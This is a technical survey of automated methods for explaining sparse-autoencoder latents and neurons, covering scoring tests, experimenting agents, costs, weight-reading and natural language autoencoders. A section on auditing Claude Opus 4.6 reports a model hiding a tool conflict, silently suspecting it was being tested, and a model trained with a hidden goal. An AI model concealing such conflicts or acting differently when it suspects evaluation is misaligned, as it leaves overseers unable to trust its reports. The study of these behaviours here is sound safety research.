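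This reply defends SAEs but not the explanation scores. It is consistent with the measurements of Heap and colleagues, who do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what models learn. They recommend running the same test on a copy of the model with random weights as a routine baseline. This requires training another SAE but scoring only a small sample of its latents.

The scores do detect some failures. When Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random weights on a trained Gemma model, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. A low average score is therefore a useful warning of a problem, though a high one is only weak evidence that there are no problems.

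### What a good score certifies

If the test has no leaks, a good fuzzing or detection score shows that the explanation helps a language model distinguish where a latent fires from where it does not. That is enough to discard many bad labels and to compare explainers or prompts by their average scores over a few hundred latents. A team that only wants to compare dictionaries may not need explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes ways to score latents directly, so that the explainer's performance does not affect the results.

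An explanation can score well without being specific. Random non-activating excerpts rarely contain the word that the latent responds to, so scoring on them can't test whether the word's context matters. Paulo and colleagues note that many existing explanations don't distinguish a latent from its closest neighbors.

Harder excerpts would help, such as ones on which a similar latent fires but the latent being explained does not. They use no more scorer tokens than random excerpts, so most of the extra cost comes from finding them. By the standards of Lamsiyah and colleagues, using them would also move a label from moderate to stronger support. For large dictionaries, harder excerpts are probably a better use of money than a more capable scorer.

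A low score can also mislead, because some latents are easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the texts that activate them. One latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words connected with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Among the latents that Paulo and colleagues tested in that layer, those with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Discarding every latent that fails a low-compute test would therefore remove some whose effect on the output is easy to explain.

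## Explanations by agents that run experiments

A single-prompt explainer writes its explanation before any test, so it cannot use the results to revise it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, in this case the subject model. It reads the excerpts and forms a hypothesis. It then writes texts that should make the latent fire and texts that should not, runs them through the subject model, and revises the hypothesis to fit the results. Some agents also strengthen or suppress the latent to see how the model's output changes.

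Experiments can settle questions that the top examples leave open. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Qwen3-4B whose single-prompt label was "English negative contractions". The paper's agent tried sentences with "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the latent, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

### One latent, step by step

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show the full record of their agent's work on one Gemma 2 latent. The agent started from an existing label that described the latent as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting.

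For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. The subject model processes all 24, and a program compares the activations:

**effect size = (mean activation on the first 12 − mean activation on the other 12) ÷ standard deviation**

The original label had an effect size of 0, so texts that fitted it activated the latent no more than other texts did. The agent then proposed that the latent responds to informal French in discussions of technology. Its revisions had effect sizes of 2.24, 2.53, −0.72 and 1.39, in that order. The agent kept the second, which also ranked best across six other measures.

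The third revision had almost the same meaning as the first, so the drop probably came from the test texts, and 24 texts may be too few to give a reliable result. The experiment still revealed more than the usual yes-or-no detection test. On a small test of that kind, the original label scored 0.89 and every revision scored 1.00, which would have given little reason to doubt the original.

Over 26 latents, an average run with GPT-4o-mini took 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and 176 seconds. The paper gives only these totals, but they fit the following breakdown:

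| Stage | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 1 | About 700 |
| Each of four rounds: write test texts, criticize the results, revise | 3 | About 4,000 |
| Whole run | 13 | 16,867 |

The API fees came to $0.0061 per latent in May 2026, about 30 times the price of a single prompt. These fees may not include all the scoring. Four of the seven measures need a language model, and even one call per measure for each of the five hypotheses would take 20 calls.

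The agent can also intervene on the model. It strengthened a latent that seemed to respond to Spanish and had the model continue "Hello, my name is". The normal continuation was about Michael at the University of Iowa, and the altered one was about Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica.

### What a longer investigation costs

Agents that choose their own next step can cost far more than a single prompt. In the 2026 LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne put the cost at $0.39 to $1.70 per latent with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. That is about 2,000 to 8,500 times the $0.0002 for a single prompt with GPT-4o-mini. Explaining all 16,384 latents in the dictionary they studied would cost between $6,400 and $28,000 with the agent, compared with about $3 with single prompts.

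Part of the difference comes from the price of the model. Haiku's list price is $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so EleutherAI's short prompt from 2024 would cost about $0.0011 with Haiku. The agent costs 350 to 1,500 times as much.

Much of the rest probably comes from rereading. Each time an agent uses a tool, the language model has to receive the whole transcript again. If each of n steps adds t tokens, the total is:

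**tokens read = t × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

A run of 50 steps with 2,000 tokens each produces a transcript of 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million tokens because it rereads the transcript at each step. Discounts for repeated text reduce the cost considerably. Parkhamchuk and Payne's long runs came to between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens. Even if all 60,000 tokens in the shortest run were output, they would cost only $0.30. This is less than the lowest reported price, so the bills probably include some rereading.

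### Whether the explanations are better

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent to fix specific faults in automated explanations. They had read the explanations that EleutherAI's delphi library produced for 50 latents in Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the latent's effect on the output would have explained it better. Two were wrong and three were hard to read. The agent had tools for each problem, including tools to test hypotheses, steer the model and save notes. It could also score its own drafts.

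On 27 latents, it did no better than delphi's single prompt:

| Explanations from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Delphi and the agent each had the best explanation for 13 latents, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The agent's access to the score seems to have done some harm. On one latent, it tested four theories over five rounds, then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation to gain 2%, without running more experiments. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

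The human experts' low scores suggest that the tests miss something. For one latent, delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert added that the latent also fires in "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that careful qualifications make an explanation harder for a scorer to apply. They consider the human explanations better, but they set the criteria themselves, and the experts were trying to meet those criteria.

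SAGE did better against its baseline. Han and colleagues divide the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. An explainer proposes four hypotheses from ten top examples, a designer writes test texts, and an analyzer reads the activations. A reviewer then accepts, rejects, or refines each hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different test. More than one hypothesis can be accepted, so the final explanation can cover a latent with several meanings.

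The comparison tested SAGE on 120 latents from three models against a baseline that gave GPT-5 the same examples in a single prompt. In one test, generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the explanation, and the score is the fraction that activate the latent at least half as strongly as its best example. SAGE raised the average from 0.30 to 0.59. On simulation with unseen excerpts, it raised the average from 0.64 to 0.71. The first test closely resembles what the agent does while it works, so the smaller gain on simulation is probably the better guide to how much the explanations improved.

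The gain may be larger for latents that are hard to interpret. On these, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) report 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than existing methods in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*. One such latent had seemed impossible to interpret until the researchers' agent found that it fires on tokens that express conceptual parallelism.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original explanation against four revisions. Since four of the five candidates were revisions, picking one at random would select a revision 80% of the time. A revision came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. On this measure, the two stronger models' revisions were about as good as their first attempts, and GPT-4o-mini's were worse on average.

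Longer investigations are not necessarily better. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to explain neurons and found that scores leveled off after about five rounds. Goodfire has also used agents to explain neurons. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gave 20 interpretability tasks to ten configurations of frontier agents. Their success depended on rigorous tests and informative counterexamples rather than on how much they explored. The agents came close to an expert reference at telling concepts apart by their activations, but were much weaker at steering the model.

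### What activates a latent and what it does

DAFI (September 2026) writes three explanations for each latent: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to say, and how the two are connected. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on Gemma-2-2B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's language model. The agent can take up to ten rounds and repeats only the steps that affect a failed part.

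They score the input explanation on two kinds of text. Coverage is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the latent. Rejection is the share of near misses, texts on a closely related subject, that leave it inactive. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, had already used similar sentences to expose explanations that were too broad. The two shares combine into one score:

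**input score = 2 × coverage × rejection ÷ (coverage + rejection)**

On 100 latents, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%. SAGE did worst on the near misses, rejecting only 72.8% of them. DAFI also used slightly fewer tokens per latent, 758,000 compared with SAGE's 796,000.

Running more experiments doesn't explain all of DAFI's lead. Its first draft already scored 82.1%, and revision added 9.3 points. DAFI also revises its explanations to improve this score and keeps the version from the best round, whereas SAGE was designed around different tests.

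Revision helped much more on the output side. To test an output explanation, Liu and colleagues strengthen the latent in texts that activate it and record which tokens become more or less likely. An explanation scores higher for covering the promoted tokens and lower for covering suppressed ones. Over 250 latents, the score rose from 32.5% for first drafts to 69.5% after revision. The share of latents for which all three explanations passed rose from 8% to 80%. An earlier output-side method, Token Change, used only 4,840 tokens per latent but scored 27.8% on the 100 latents where DAFI scored 66.7%.

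Both the input and output explanations passed for 215 latents, and in 70.7% of these the two had different meanings. The two meanings were usually clearly connected. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and another responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading". In 7% of cases the researchers found no connection, as with a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

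The exact percentage depends on which meanings count as different. Two researchers who labeled the relation for 40 latents agreed on only 70% of them, and the category of different meanings includes a latent that responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes". Some difference is also expected, because a language model predicts what comes next, which often does not repeat what came before.

Even an accurate description of the input can leave out what someone most needs to know. One latent in the study responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Its label on Neuronpedia is about isolation and individualism, so someone searching the labels for latents that make a model's language hostile would probably miss it. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that the input explanation is wrong for about 15% of latents. This is compatible with DAFI's much higher figure because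 most of DAFI's input explanations are correct but incomplete.

Agents may not study how a latent affects the model's output unless doing so raises their score. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a steering tool but rarely used it, because the results did not improve its detection or fuzzing scores. For one latent that anticipates words related to applications, an expert's explanation of its effect on the output scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of its input scored 85.5%.

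### Speed and access to the model

The published runs differ enormously in size:

| Method | Date | Tokens per latent | Reported API cost per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | May 2026 | 727 | $0.0002 |
| Agent (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | May 2026 | 16,867 | $0.0061 |
| Agent (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | 2026 | 60,000–350,000 in long runs | $0.39–1.70 |
| DAFI | September 2026 | 758,000 | – |
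| SAGE, as run by Liu and colleagues | September 2026 | 796,000 | – |
| Claude Code, as run by Liu and colleagues | September 2026 | 13.3 million | – |

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 25 latents with DAFI's pipeline and the same language model. It averaged 94.0% on input and 54.8% on output. It used 17 times as many tokens as DAFI, and its descriptions were slightly better for the input but worse for the output.

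An agent must wait for each result before choosing the next experiment, so more hardware cannot shorten a single run by much. At 176 seconds per latent, one agent would need 5.6 years to explain a million latents, and 1,000 agents working in parallel would need two days. DAFI is slower because a full pass through its pipeline takes 8 to 10 minutes and an average latent needs about three rounds, though many rounds repeat only some of the steps. At 20 minutes per latent, 1,000 agents would need two weeks to explain a million latents.

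All these agents need the subject model running while they work, whereas a single-prompt explainer needs only a file of excerpts, which a team can collect in one pass and use months later. The experiments require little computation. Testing five hypotheses on 24 short texts each takes perhaps 2,400 tokens, which Goodfire's eight-GPU setup for Kimi K2 could process in a fifth of a second. The GPUs would sit idle for the rest of the 176 seconds the agent spends on each latent. At the 2024 price of $1.79 per GPU-hour, reserving them for one agent would cost about $0.70 per latent, over 100 times the API fees. If 100 agents shared the machine, the cost per latent would fall below a cent.

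Live access lets an agent find activating texts without a corpus. DAFI can run each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary through the model on its own, then repeat the scan with a different context. One latent fired on none of the tokens alone, but fired on 39 of them after the word "Despite", including "flawless". Explanations that started from such scans reached an input score of 88.5%, slightly lower than the 91.4% with Neuronpedia's examples. The first scan can be reused for every latent, while follow-up scans added about 83,000 tokens per latent on average. For up to about 50 latents, by token count, scanning the vocabulary therefore takes less computation than Neuronpedia's corpus pass of 4.7 million tokens.

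### When the extra cost pays

Even the expensive agents are affordable for a few hundred latents. At Parkhamchuk and Payne's prices, 500 latents would cost between $195 and $850, which is little compared with a researcher's time. The agents are most worth the money when someone plans to act on the explanation, for instance by suppressing a latent in a deployed model. In that case, tests on near misses and on the output matter more than a small gain in detection score. Choosing which few hundred latents to investigate may be harder than covering the cost.

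The cheaper agent costs $0.0061 per latent, which is affordable for whole dictionaries and about what Paulo and colleagues estimated for one detection test with Llama 3.1 70B. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the cost is about $0.10 per latent at the prices Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list. Since their rankings do not show that revisions beat first attempts, it would be sensible to try such an agent on a few hundred latents before paying for the rest.

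Some of what an agent learns on one latent carries over to others. DAFI saves its successful revisions as short written lessons. After it had worked on 120 latents, the share of new latents for which all three explanations passed had risen from 58% to 92%, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the improvement in the pass rate came from the first 20 latents. When Liu and colleagues reused the lessons on a Qwen model, token use fell by 14.5%.

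Experiments can also provide training data for a cheaper explainer, so that a team needs to run them on only a sample of latents. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer that reads a latent's direction instead of excerpts. The explainer wrote several candidate explanations for each training latent, and another language model wrote texts to fit each candidate. The researchers ran these texts through the subject model to see which ones activated the latent. They then trained the explainer to prefer the candidate that worked best over a plausible one that worked less well, and repeated the process once with the improved explainer.

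On unseen latents from three models, Choi and colleagues' distilled explainer had an average generative accuracy of 49%, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41% for GPT-5 with single prompts. It was trained to do well on almost exactly this measure, but it also scored highest on most of the others. A full agent could supply better training examples, though it would cost more. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would take between $780 and $3,400 to explain 2,000 latents, the number used to distill the explainer.

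## Explaining latents without example texts

Almost every method so far explains a latent from texts that activate it. But a team has each latent's direction as soon as it finishes training the SAE. Explaining latents from their directions would avoid the corpus scan, which is cheap for common latents but costs about $11,000 for those that fire once in a billion tokens. It could also explain latents that never fired in the corpus.

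### Reading the weights

At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The same multiplication works on a latent's direction, d:

**token scores = W × LayerNorm(d)**

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes latents with a method called VocabProj. The method applies LayerNorm, the model's own rescaling step, to a latent's vector and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The latent promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. GPT-4o-mini then writes a description from the top and bottom 50 tokens.

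They estimate that VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for all the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3.9 × 10¹⁶ for finding examples in 3.2 million tokens of text. This ratio of 140 is too high, because it assumes six operations per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training. Reading text takes about two, so the ratio is closer to 50. Either way, VocabProj saves only the cost of the scan, which is a few dollars at most for a text of that length, and the explainer still costs money to run.

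Their other method, TokenChange, runs 32 short random prompts through the model with and without artificially strengthening the latent, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. The estimate for this method is even lower, but it corresponds to only about 8,000 tokens in total, and every latent needs its own run. At 1,024 tokens per latent, TokenChange processes more text than the corpus scan for more than about 3,100 latents.

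Token lists are better at describing a latent's effects than at describing what activates it. In one test, a language model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. A description passed if the first five activated the latent more on average. On SAE latents from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 20% of VocabProj's descriptions passed, compared with 56% of those based on example texts. In another test, a judge used the description to pick which of three sets of texts came from strengthening the latent. On Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time with VocabProj's descriptions, compared with 49.2% for example-based ones and 33% for guessing. VocabProj did worse on this test in early layers. It also works poorly for latents that vocabulary tokens cannot easily describe, such as one that tracks position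 in a text.

The token lists can help with latents that appear to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents in Gemma-2-2B with no recorded activations and built prompts from their lists. In the residual stream, 62% of these latents activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% in the MLP layers. Often the prompt needed only one token after the beginning-of-text marker.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) also do without the explainer. One latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", a list that hardly needs a written explanation. To find such latents automatically, they check whether the top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and whether the latent's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three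 checks.

Those percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the latents that passed seem to affect the scores of their tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, switching off a latent that passed changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable latent that failed.

They also compared each latent's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings to find the tokens that activate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this works for many latents in the first few layers and almost none after the first third of the model. The output lists work for almost none in the early layers and for over half in the last. Around layer 11 of 32, either method works for fewer than 1% of latents. Some of the others may have functions that a token list can't show, such as directing attention in the next layer.

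A token list can also include tokens that don't activate the latent, because a match in the weights may be noise. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes *WeightLens*, which adds a check that takes little compute. It collects tokens that match the latent's encoder weights, adds those already assigned to strongly connected latents in earlier layers, and keeps only the tokens that activate the latent when run through the model. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

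Where WeightLens worked, its descriptions were about as good as example-based ones or better, except that the latents also fired on more text that the descriptions didn't cover. The latents it failed on depend on context, and example-based labels for them were poor too. So reading the weights saves the most on latents that an ordinary explainer already handles well. For the others, Golimblevskaia and colleagues went back to using a corpus of 24 million tokens and a language model. WeightLens also needs transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it cannot label existing SAEs.

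### Putting a direction into words

A language model turns activations into text when it answers a question, so it might also be able to turn a latent's direction into text. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt such as "What does X mean?" and replaced the residual stream at X with the direction, multiplied by some scale. The model then wrote the explanation. They adapted the idea from Patchscopes and SelfIE, two earlier methods for getting models to describe their own internal states.

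This method needs only the subject model. Gemma 2B was cheaper to run than GPT-4, the usual explainer, but the saving would shrink or disappear with a frontier model as the subject. The main difficulty in *Self-explaining SAE features* was choosing the scale, which strongly affected explanation quality.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models explain their own features significantly better after a small amount of fine-tuning than with untrained self-explanation. It also reports that a model explained its own features better than other models did, even more capable ones. If this holds for larger models, the best explainer for a frontier model would be a copy of that model, which only its developer can train.

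Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, published the most detailed account of such training in August 2026. Their prompt is the same for every latent and ends with "The target concept is:". At one layer, they add the latent's direction to the activations of the last four prompt tokens:

**new activation = old activation + 0.2 × n × d ÷ |d|**

Here n is the average length of those activations, so every direction is inserted at the same relative strength. The model completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens. During training, the layers up to the insertion point stay fixed so that directions keep their meaning, and the later layers learn to produce existing Neuronpedia labels. SAEExplainer (He et al.) takes directions as input too, but it also learns from experiments on the subject model.

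Training the largest version, based on Gemma 3 27B, took about two hours on four A100 GPUs. At the 2024 price of $1.79 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $14. The results varied widely with the model and layer:

| Verbalizer | Training labels | Agreement with existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16, no training | 0 | 1.6% |
| Same layer | 1,500 | 36.4% |
| Same layer | 48,000 | 52.3% |
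| Gemma 3 27B, layer 53 | 24,000 | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 24,000 | 37.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 48,000 | 5.5% |

These figures are for 1,000 unseen latents per dictionary. On 200 latents near the start of the dictionary, where its training method puts the most important ones, the best verbalizer reached 80.5% agreement. A language model judged agreement leniently, accepting two labels that were strongly associated.

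When the verbalizer's explanation disagrees with Neuronpedia's label, the verbalizer is not always wrong. For example, one latent fires on the word "forever" in all sorts of contexts. Neuronpedia's label for it was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer's explanation was "forever".

A bigger problem is that the test covers only latents with good existing labels. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random latents from layer 31 and found no coherent pattern in the top examples of 155. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label. A language-model filter therefore removed most latents before training and testing, and the scores do not measure how well the verbalizer explains the removed ones. The verbalizer also learned only from latents with usable example texts, so its accuracy is unknown for very rare latents, where avoiding the scan would help most.

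Without further training, the same verbalizer reached 64.4% agreement on a different dictionary of 65,000 latents for the same layer. Reusing it for a different model requires an adapter, a single matrix that converts one model's directions into the other's. The adapter is trained on ordinary text run through both models, so it needs no labels. With an adapter, the 27B verbalizer did about as well on the 1B model's latents as a verbalizer trained for them (18.2% compared with 17.6%), but somewhat worse on the 4B model's (32.8% compared with 37.6%). All the models are from the Gemma 3 family and share a tokenizer.

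### When a trained explainer pays off

A trained explainer has an upfront cost and then a lower price per latent. It saves money when:

**training cost ÷ (old price per latent − new price per latent) < number of latents**

Meng and colleagues do not report a price per latent, but it is possible to estimate one. The prompt and answer together are about 65 tokens, which a 27-billion-parameter model could process for a million latents in about 8 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Generating text is less efficient than that, so $50 per million latents is a reasonable assumption. With GPT-4o-mini at EleutherAI's July 2024 price of $160 per million, the calculation is:

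$14 ÷ ($0.00016 − $0.00005) ≈ 130,000 latents

That treats the training labels as free, as they were for Meng and colleagues. A team starting from nothing would have to buy them, and because the filter rejects so many, it might have to label a whole dictionary of 262,144 latents to get enough. The last column of this table adds that cost, but not the cost of filtering:

| Old explainer | Old price per latent | Latents to break even, with free labels | Further latents to break even, after buying labels |
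|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | $0.00016 | 130,000 | 510,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (July 2024) | $0.0034 | 4,300 | 270,000 |
| GPT-5.2 (April 2026) | $0.0098 | 1,500 | 265,000 |

With an expensive explainer, the break-even point is close to the number of labels bought. A team that had labeled one dictionary with GPT-5.2 would save money by using the verbalizer on a second dictionary at the same layer, if the second were at least as large. Other layers would probably need their own verbalizers, since Meng and colleagues trained a separate one for each.

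Compared with using GPT-4o-mini, a team could save at most $110 per million latents, which is too little to justify worse labels. Checking the labels would also bring back much of the cost. Detection and fuzzing scores both require texts that activate the latent, so a team that wants them has to scan a corpus anyway.

### Explaining activations instead of latents

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without a dictionary and describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at Anthropic from two copies of the subject model. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the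 activation. Training reduces the error:

**error = |h − R(V(h))|²**

Nobody has to know what the activation means, because a description counts as good if the reconstructor can work from it.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the verbalizer and reconstructor both first learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer learns to write a summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct that activation from the summary. At this stage they typically recover 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to favor those that lead to the best reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps improving. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance.

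For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1,700, over 100 times as much as training SAEVerbalizer on the same model. Like SAEVerbalizer, an NLA reads activations from a single layer.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Each description requires about 500 output tokens from a model as large as the subject model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

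A labeled dictionary has the opposite cost structure. The team pays for the labels once, and reading another transcript then takes only a pass through the subject model and the encoder. With an NLA there are no labels to buy, but every activation costs money:

**total cost = training cost + activations read × cost per description**

At $5 per million output tokens, the list price for Claude Haiku 4.5, one NLA description would cost $0.0025, and describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost $25. Explaining and scoring a dictionary of 262,144 latents at the GPT-5.2 price of $0.0235 each would cost about $6,200. The same money would buy 2.5 million NLA descriptions, enough to describe every token in 250 such transcripts or 50 tokens in each of 49,000 transcripts. Excluding the cost of training the NLA and the SAE, an NLA is cheaper for investigating a few hundred conversations,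 and a dictionary is cheaper for monitoring everything a model does.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs for that kind of investigation when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

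Another test used a calculation tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis based on SAE latents supported this.

NLAs also picked up signs that the model suspected a test but didn't say so. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, they flagged two, both about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

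The compute needed for each description probably limited these results. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the short passage in which the model said so. But reading more descriptions might not have helped much, because even tokens right next to such passages had descriptions that did not mention a test.

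Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to pursue a hidden goal. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the goal without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success rate in any setup. The NLA had to be trained on the right layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but never the idea behind them.

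### False statements

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For example, one description for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined. Claims about the general theme were more often true than names or quotations.

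Researchers can check a description's statements about the text against the text itself, but they can't check its statements about what the model believes this way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

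Repetition is a more useful sign, because claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers measured this by reading the last ten tokens of each text instead of one. At the assumed price, that raises the cost of reading a text from 0.25 cents to 2.5 cents, about the same as explaining and scoring a latent with GPT-5.2.

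## Explaining the model's own neurons instead

NLAs avoid the need for a dictionary by describing whole activations. Another way to avoid one is to label the subject model's own neurons, as OpenAI did in 2023. The neurons already exist when the model is finished, and the architecture fixes their number. Most researchers turned to SAEs because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in 2026 several groups argued that neurons are much easier to understand than they had seemed.

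### Counting the neurons

Most current language models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

g = gate weights · x

u = up weights · x

**activation = SiLU(g) × u**

The SiLU function leaves a large positive g almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero, so g works as a gate. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If u is negative, the activation usually is too, and the neuron adds a vector in the opposite direction.

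Researchers therefore often treat the two signs of a neuron as separate units, or sides. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active side responds to roughly one direction. With the gate open, the activation is close to g × u, which equals ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)². Inputs that match the sum of the two sets of weights make the activation strongly positive, and inputs that match their difference make it strongly negative. Each side is similar to a latent in that it reads roughly one direction and writes another.

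Many large models are mixtures of experts, which split each MLP block into many small ones, called experts, each with its own neurons. A router sends each token to a few experts. According to specifications reproduced by the hosting company DeepInfra, each of the 40 layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 of these experts plus a shared one that processes every token, each with 512 neurons. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives similar details for a Korean model with 688 billion parameters.

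| Subject model | Calculation | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 layers × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 layers × 21,504 | 1,333,248 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 layers × 257 experts × 512 | 5,263,360 |
| A.X K2 | 18,432 + 60 layers × 257 experts × 2,048 | 31,598,592 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion parameters ÷ (3 × 7,168) | About 46 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion parameters ÷ (3 × 3,584) | Roughly 260 million |

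The last two rows are estimates. A gated neuron has three lists of weights, two for reading and one for writing, and each list is as long as the vector the expert works on. Dividing the parameter count by three times that length gives the number of neurons, if nearly all the parameters are in the experts. For A.X K2, this method is off by about 1%. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain because it uses the configuration in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) and assumes that the experts work on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers.

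Gemma Scope 2's basic set for Gemma 3 27B has 52 million latents, 39 times the model's number of neurons, and the full set has 207 million, or 155 times. Kimi K2 has fewer than 52 million neurons, although it has nearly 40 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B. But mixtures of experts have many more neurons than older models, and Kimi K3 may have more than 207 million.

Public collections of neurons are also smaller than those of latents. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Neuronpedia has pages for over 64 million latents from the Gemma 3 family alone.

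### Why neurons may be good enough

The broadest argument for explaining neurons comes from Nick Cammarata, who began the 2023 OpenAI project that helped start automated labeling. That project found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

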